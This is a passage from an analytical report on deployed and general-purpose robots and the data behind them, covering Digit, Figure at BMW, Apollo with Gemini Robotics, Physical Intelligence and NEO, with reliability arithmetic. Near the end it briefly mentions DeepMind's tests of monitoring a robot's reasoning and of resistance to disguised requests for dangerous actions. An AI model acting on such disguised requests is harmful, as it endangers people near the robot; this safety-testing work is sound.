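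Paxton's point about rare failures is weaker for a large fleet. Ambi's fleet had logged 250,000 hours by February 2026, which at three drops an hour would mean about 750,000 drops. A single packing arm at 99.9 percent reliability would need 285 years of continuous work to fail that many times. The fleet's record is therefore a very good source for an engineer trying to improve how the robots handle an awkward kind of parcel.

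His point about sameness holds up better, and Amazon's experience supports it. Hudson and colleagues often found that they had data for "only a small manifold of the total space". Their rules put the largest item that would fit into the smallest gap, so nearly all the examples were similar tight fits. To give the learned planner other examples, Amazon had the robot choose a routine at random or accept a riskier fit up to 5 percent of the time. At the robot's usual pace, that is up to 13 experiments an hour. A company can therefore get some variety from working robots by accepting a few more failures, but the data will still cover only the job the robots already do.

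Paxton makes an exception for driving, because that one job is valuable enough to justify collecting almost unlimited data. Cars also encounter unplanned situations on the street, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. Paxton thinks robots could encounter a similar stream of new situations in homes if companies operate them remotely for tasks they can't yet do. But many households would first have to let a robot in, and homes are where engineers can restrict the job least.

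A warehouse falls between these cases. It has a huge variety of objects, which proved valuable in earlier experiments, but only one location and one or two kinds of movement. A fleet of packing arms should therefore learn a great deal about gripping unfamiliar products and almost nothing about opening drawers. If Goldberg's flywheel leads to general-purpose robots, it will probably require many companies' fleets to do different jobs and share their recordings. Paxton's view is similar. He expects larger numbers of robots doing interesting things to solve the problem eventually, provided that others can use their data.

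Fleet data may also make other data more useful. At the Stanford panel, Physical Intelligence's researchers reported that human video transferred better to robots when the training mix included many different robot bodies, but Ambi's fleet has only a few. In February 2026, Ambi began licensing its picking, placing and inspection skills for use on other makers' robots, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ambi Robotics advances physical AI by licensing its hard-earned robot skills* (2026). If those skills work on unfamiliar arms with little new data, that would be better evidence for the flywheel than another 50 million parcels handled by its existing robots.

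## General-purpose robots in factories, warehouses and homes

Ambi's sorters, Amazon's stowing robots and Waymo's cars each do one kind of job. Other companies sell robots, or the models that control them, as general-purpose. If one robot could both load welding fixtures and sort parts, a factory could spread the robot's price over several jobs too small to justify separate machines. Some of these robots now work at customers' sites, but nearly all the public figures about them come from their makers, who decide what to count.

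### Moving totes with Digit

Digit, a two-legged humanoid, has the longest operating record. Its maker, Agility Robotics, reports more than 65,000 hours of operation for the current model, Digit 4, over nearly three years. Customers include the logistics company GXO, the parts maker Schaeffler, Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm. Verdict also lists the online retailer Mercado Libre.

Digit 4 runs two hours for each hour it charges, so it can work at most 16 hours a day. Four robots working that much for three years would log about 70,000 hours, slightly more than the whole Digit fleet has logged. Since at least five companies have used Digit, each site probably had very few robots, the robots were idle much of the time, or most of them arrived recently. Ambi's parcel sorters ran for about 193,000 hours in four years.

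Digit 4 has mostly been used to move totes. At GXO's warehouse near Atlanta it has moved 100,000 of them, with about 98 percent accuracy "while on-task". Agility doesn't define accuracy, and "while on-task" presumably excludes charging and breakdowns. If accuracy means the share of totes moved correctly, about 2,000 were moved incorrectly. That failure rate could be acceptable, because a robot moving one tote a minute would fail about once every 50 minutes and, at two minutes per fix, would need less than two and a half minutes of help an hour.

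Agility could replace this guess with a measurement, because its fleet software, Arc, reports throughput and mean time between incidents to customers. The company has published neither figure. It calls the deployments commercial but does not give a price.

The next model, Digit 5, had more than $300 million in orders by May 2026, all subject to milestones in the contracts. Those milestones would be informative, because they presumably set how fast and reliable a robot has to be before a customer will pay for it. Agility expects to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027. It announced the robot while preparing to go public through a merger, so it also has investors to persuade.

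### Loading welding fixtures at BMW

The best-documented pilot took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025), two Figure 02 humanoids took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them together. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded.

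Figure's targets gave the robot 84 seconds to complete a cycle of three parts, including 37 seconds for loading, and required it to put each part within 5 millimetres of its place. The robot was supposed to get all three parts right in more than 99 percent of cycles in a shift, without anyone having to pause or reset it.

The last target, a shift without interventions, is much harder to meet than 99 percent accuracy. At 84 seconds a cycle, a ten-hour shift contains about 430 cycles, so 99 percent accuracy allows about four bad loads. The robot would have to notice and correct all four by itself. Figure says it logged every intervention, but Assembly Magazine points out that the company has not shared how well the robots met any of the targets.

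The robots loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, which averages roughly 72 parts an hour, or one set of three every 150 seconds. That is 56 percent of the required pace of about 129 parts an hour. The robots may still have kept up with the line, because the hours could include time when the line had stopped or the fixture was full. Figure's claim that the robots helped to build 30,000 cars adds no further evidence, since 90,000 parts make 30,000 sets of three.

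Figure also hasn't compared the robots with the people who do this job, or said whether BMW paid for the work.

### From the first trial to daily shifts

BMW's first trial of Figure 02 at Spartanburg lasted several weeks, and BMW Group reported that the robot inserted sheet-metal parts into fixtures. After the trial, no Figure robots remained at the plant, and BMW Group had no definite timetable for bringing them back. The two companies continued to collect data and train the robots.

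Figure had robots at the plant for testing within six months of getting the first Figure 02 working, and within ten months they were working every weekday on an active assembly line. Going from plant tests to steady operation therefore took about four months. The 1,250 hours amount to 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks, so daily production took up only about half of what Figure calls an 11-month deployment.

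Much of the work in between concerned the site rather than the robot's controller. BMW Group says it was essential to involve the people responsible for IT, occupational safety, production processes and shop-floor logistics early on. According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), BMW also added safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage. Engineers connected the robot to BMW's existing robotics software through standard interfaces. Figure built calibration tools for use on the factory floor so that different robots would perform alike.

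BMW found that the move from laboratory to production went faster than expected, and that movements trained in the laboratory soon ran stably in regular shifts. This is good news for learned controllers, but BMW had picked a favourable site. Spartanburg's body shop was already highly automated, transport robots delivered nearly all the material, and the workers had experience with new machines. Other customers may need longer. In January 2026 Robert Playter, chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said customers typically take two to three years to adjust their operations and get used to robots working alongside people. Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026) reports that he expected his company's humanoids to start factory tests that year and be deployed in 2028.

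The forearm of Figure's robot, which packs three joints and their electronics into a small, hot space, failed more often than any other part. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot, Figure 03, removing a circuit board and the cables that moved with the joint. A larger model or a better planner would not have prevented those failures.

BMW has since made its approval process more formal. Its staff assess a robot on paper, test it on real BMW jobs in the manufacturer's laboratory, and try it briefly in a plant before starting a pilot. In Leipzig, they are taking AEON, a wheeled humanoid from the Swedish technology group Hexagon, through these stages. AEON had its first test in the plant in December 2025, and BMW planned another from April 2026 and a pilot from the summer. BMWBLOG reports a target of two robots in full production by the end of 2026, about a year after the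 first plant test.

### Kitting parts at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind announced its newest VLA in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable. The announcement included a test with Mercedes-Benz and the humanoid maker Apptronik, whose Apollo 2 robot worked on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the robot moved metal brackets from bins of loose parts into trays in the order the cars needed them, a task car makers call kitting. It corrected gaps in the trays without help and succeeded 96 percent of the time.

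The robot used a combined system in which one Gemini model tracked progress through the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). According to the same article, DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, how long the robot worked or the pace of the line.

A 96 percent success rate is hard to interpret without the number of trials. With 96 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could be from 90 to 99 percent. With 24 in 25, it could be as low as 80 percent. It also matters whether an attempt was one bracket or a whole tray. If it was one bracket, the robot would get all ten brackets in a tray right only about 66 percent of the time, unless it corrected its mistakes. If it was a whole tray and the line ran at one tray a minute, someone would have to fix a tray about every 25 minutes.

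Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models improved a great deal in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. This matches BMW's experience, and it means the 96 percent figure is for a robot trained on this job. Results from the previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, give an idea of how such robots perform across many jobs. On an Apollo robot in the laboratory, it succeeded 92 percent of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 percent at screwing one in, 44 percent at tying a rubbish bag and 32 percent at using a dustpan, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. DeepMind says the new model's success rates are 30 to 100 percent higher, depending on the task, so a rate of 40 percent would rise to between 52 and 80 percent.

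Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, expects that closing the remaining 4 percent gap to nearly error-free repetitive work will be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Carolina Parada, who heads DeepMind's robotics work, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and being able to do a broad range of tasks. Chris Paxton similarly says that deployed robots become reliable by doing less.

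### Skild's model on server lines in Houston

Skild's deployment has the fewest published details. In March 2026 the company said its model would control robots on Foxconn's assembly lines in Houston, which build racks of NVIDIA's Blackwell servers. The companies called this an early commercial deployment. The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* doesn't report hours, output, interventions or which assembly steps the robots do. The companies are also financially connected, since NVIDIA is one of Skild's main investors and the line makes NVIDIA's products.

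Skild announced partnerships with the robot makers ABB and Universal Robots at the same time. Deepak Pathak, its chief executive, said that companies with hundreds of thousands of robots already at work would establish the data flywheel. This is his answer to the problem that robots need data to become useful but must be useful before companies will deploy them to collect it. The data may be less valuable than he expects, though, if most of the robots repeat one movement all day. Factories would also have to choose Skild's model over programs that already work, which they are most likely to do on lines where the product changes often.

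### A shared model for laundries and packing stations

Physical Intelligence supplies models to companies that build and run their own robots. 中村 (2026) reports that Weave uses one on a robot that folds clothes in a San Francisco laundry, and that Ultra, which packs orders in warehouses, uses the same kind of model. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of its Pi API to more customers. A customer uploads recordings of its own job, and Physical Intelligence uses them to train the model further on its own servers. The customer's robot then receives movement commands over the internet.

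Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a common routine among these companies. They record demonstrations, train the model, run it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. For example, a laundry robot that kept failing on inside-out garments would need more demonstrations of them. One early user, Almond, got a robot to smooth the edges of metal spacers after four days of this routine. Another, Actor, uses a model to run a wheel loader that fills a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah. The loader has no operator inside, though someone may supervise it from outside.

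The list of users includes Formic, which requires at least 99.98 percent reliability. This shows that Formic is interested, but not that any model has met its standard, because Physical Intelligence gives no success rates for these companies. Physical Intelligence's most useful reliability figure is still the halving of interventions on Weave's laundry robots.

According to 中村, customers still have to connect the model to the robot, adjust it, test it on site and deal with failures. Running the model on distant servers also makes the robot depend on a network connection, which a hand-written program on the robot's own computer doesn't need. Physical Intelligence admits that some early users had trouble with network connections. A robot that receives its movements in chunks can keep working through a delay shorter than one chunk, but a longer interruption leaves it with no movements to carry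 out. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs on cloud servers, and BMW had to improve its 5G, so a reliable network is becoming a normal part of site engineering for these robots.

### Remote workers in the home

General-purpose robots are much less far along in homes than in factories and warehouses. The startup 1X is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for housework, at $20,000 or $499 a month by subscription. The company says US deliveries will start in 2026, with subscriptions later and other countries from 2027. NEO arrives with only basic autonomous abilities. For unfamiliar or more complicated chores, owners can book a session in which a remote expert supervises the robot. 1X has not published what share of NEO's work needs this help.

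NEO's $499 monthly subscription suggests a limit on how much remote help 1X can provide. At $25 an hour, the whole subscription would pay for about 20 hours of remote work a month, or 40 minutes a day. In the PhAIL test, people steering a robot worked at about a quarter of their speed by hand, so 40 minutes of steering might do only ten minutes' worth of housework. Cheaper labour abroad would allow more remote help, as would an expert who can watch several robots and seldom has to steer. A company might also run at a loss for a while because the sessions produce training data. In the long run, though, NEO has to do most of its work alone to be worth its price.

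Remote help raises privacy concerns in homes that hardly arise in warehouses, because an operator with access to the robot's cameras can see inside the home. Salvador argues that buyers need to know when an operator connects, what the robot records and what happens to the recordings.

How much NEO can do alone is unknown. As an indication of the current level, Figure's Helix 2.5 finished 56 percent of its attempts in unfamiliar homes. A laundry is a much easier place to start because the robot stays in one spot, does one job, and has staff nearby who can untangle a shirt.

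### Safety approval for robots that balance

An ordinary robot arm can stop safely by cutting power to its motors and locking its brakes, but a robot that stays upright by constantly moving its legs will fall over if it does the same. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms, and if its centre of mass dropped by 0.8 metres, the fall would release about 1,000 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram box falling ten metres. Barriers are the simplest protection, but they keep the robot out of the aisles and workstations that its human shape is supposed to suit.

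Agility designed Digit 5 to work near people without barriers. When its sensors detect someone too close, the robot moves away, stops or sits down. A safety controller that is independent of the rest of the robot's software triggers these responses. The robot also uses lights and sounds to warn people of its next movement.

If Digit took three seconds to sit down, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover nearly five metres in that time, so the robot would have to react to anybody within about that distance. If someone passed once every two minutes and each pause lasted 20 seconds, the robot would lose a sixth of its output. In a busy aisle, these pauses can make a robot that is safe around people too slow to be worth having.

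ISO 25785-1, still in preparation, is to be the first international safety standard for humanoids and other robots that balance actively. A technical report, R15.108, will cover industrial robots of this kind in the United States and Canada. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is helping to write both and leads the R15.108 project. It has useful experience to contribute and an interest in rules that Digit can meet. Until these documents exist, a factory's safety staff have no agreed list of requirements for humanoids and must judge each installation separately. Agility reports that Digit was the first humanoid to pass an independent evaluation against American workplace safety standards on a customer's production line.

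Operating experience alone can't fill the gap yet. Even if Digit had never injured anyone in 65,000 hours, the $3/n$ rule would allow a true rate as high as one injury per 21,700 hours, or about one every three years for a robot working 20 hours a day. Those hours also come from Digit 4, an older robot that Agility did not design to work so close to people.

DeepMind has tested whether learned models can add protection. It reports that a method for checking the robot's reasoning while it works raised safe task completion by 43 percent when people were nearby. It also published a set of disguised requests for dangerous actions. Reports of the results differ, but both Infobae and UA.News put the best model's resistance at around 99 percent. That would not be enough protection on its own for a robot that thousands of people can talk to, so the robot still needs the independent controller and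 the force limits.

Workers also have to trust the robots. Mikell Taylor, who leads robotics strategy at General Motors, warned that erratic movement or unclear behaviour can quickly erode that trust, and that companies often underestimate how much they need to explain to employees. The problem is harder in homes, because toddlers can't be trained to keep their distance the way factory staff can.

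### What makers report and leave out

The table shows the public record for each robot or model. The last column leaves out speed compared with a person doing the same job because none of the makers has published that comparison.

| Robot or model and site | Job | Reported | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 4, GXO | Moving totes | 100,000 totes, about 98% accuracy on task; 65,000 hours over all sites | Totes per hour, interventions, price |
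| Figure 02, BMW Spartanburg | Loading metal parts for welding | 1,250 hours, 90,000 parts; barriers added | Success rate, interventions, whether BMW paid |
| Figure 03, BMW Spartanburg | Sorting parts into trolleys | A reporter watched it work | Hours, success rate, interventions |
| AEON, BMW Leipzig | Battery assembly and making components | Dates of tests, target of two robots | All results |
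| Apollo 2 with Gemini Robotics 2.5, Mercedes-Benz | Kitting brackets | 96% success in a proof of concept | Trials, hours, pace, interventions |
| Skild's model, Foxconn Houston | Work on server assembly lines | Announced as commercial | Exact jobs, all results |
| Physical Intelligence's model, Weave | Folding laundry | Interventions per load halved | Success rate, share of remote work |
| Physical Intelligence's model, Ultra | Packing orders | In use | Success rate, interventions |
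| NEO, homes | Housework | Price, remote sessions by appointment | Share of remote work, success rate |

Companies have reason to keep these numbers private, since competitors or customers negotiating a price could use them. But disclosure is possible, as Amazon showed by publishing the outcome of 100,000 stowing attempts, including the damage. Figure and Agility say they record interventions or incidents, but outsiders can't tell whether their robots need help once an hour or once a week. Because human help costs money, that difference could determine whether the robots are worth their cost.

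### How many jobs one robot does

A simple test of a general-purpose robot is how many different jobs it does on one site and how long it takes to switch between them. No robot in the table has yet been shown to pass this test at work. Figure 02 loaded sheet metal for its whole stay at Spartanburg. Digit 4 has worked for several companies, mostly moving totes. Agility promises that Digit 5 will unload pallets, tend machines, arrange parts, inspect goods and stack pallets, but customers can't test this before 2027.

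BMW's experience with Figure comes closest to showing how such a robot changes jobs. After the pilot, BMW gave Figure 03 a different task in logistics. A reporter for Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling on the move at BMW Spartanburg* watched it pick unsorted parts out of large bins and place them in order in a trolley for the assembly line. However, this was a new project with a new robot. Figure 02, which did the pilot, had already retired, and no single robot is known to have done both jobs.

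The new job is nearly the same as Apollo's at Mercedes-Benz, and Agility lists it among the skills planned for Digit 5. It is a sensible task to choose because the parts vary and lie in no particular order, so a robot that repeats one movement can't handle them. The bins and trolleys stay in place, though, and parts such as brackets keep their shape. The work resembles the packing arm's, and a fixed arm on a rail could probably do it too, so it gives little reason to pay for legs. BMW says the task recurs across car logistics, but a robot that did it at many sites would be flexible only in where it worked, since it would still do one job.

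BMW's Leipzig plant may provide the first proper test of a general-purpose robot, because the company wants to try Hexagon's AEON in both battery assembly and component production. Hexagon designed AEON to take different hands, grippers and scanning tools. If a single AEON, rather than a separate robot for each job, switches between the two within a shift without being reprogrammed, that would be a small example of general-purpose work.

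The models are more general than the robots that use them. Physical Intelligence's customers fold laundry, pack boxes and shovel gravel-sized loads with models that share the same pretraining. Each customer still adds its own recordings, hardware and site work, and each robot then mostly does one thing. This is consistent with the tests of new tasks, in which pretraining cut the data needed for each job. The evidence supports a narrower form of the scaling argument, that a large model can make single-purpose robots cheaper to create.

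A robot that does one job may be enough for a busy factory cell, since one that loads a fixture for ten hours a day has no time for a second job. The case for a robot that switches between jobs is strongest where each job is short, as in a small workshop or a home. A $20,000 home robot that does one half-hour chore sits idle for the rest of the day unless it can also cook, tidy and fold. NEO's owners will ask for all of these, and 1X plans to have a person guide the robot remotely through chores it has not learned.
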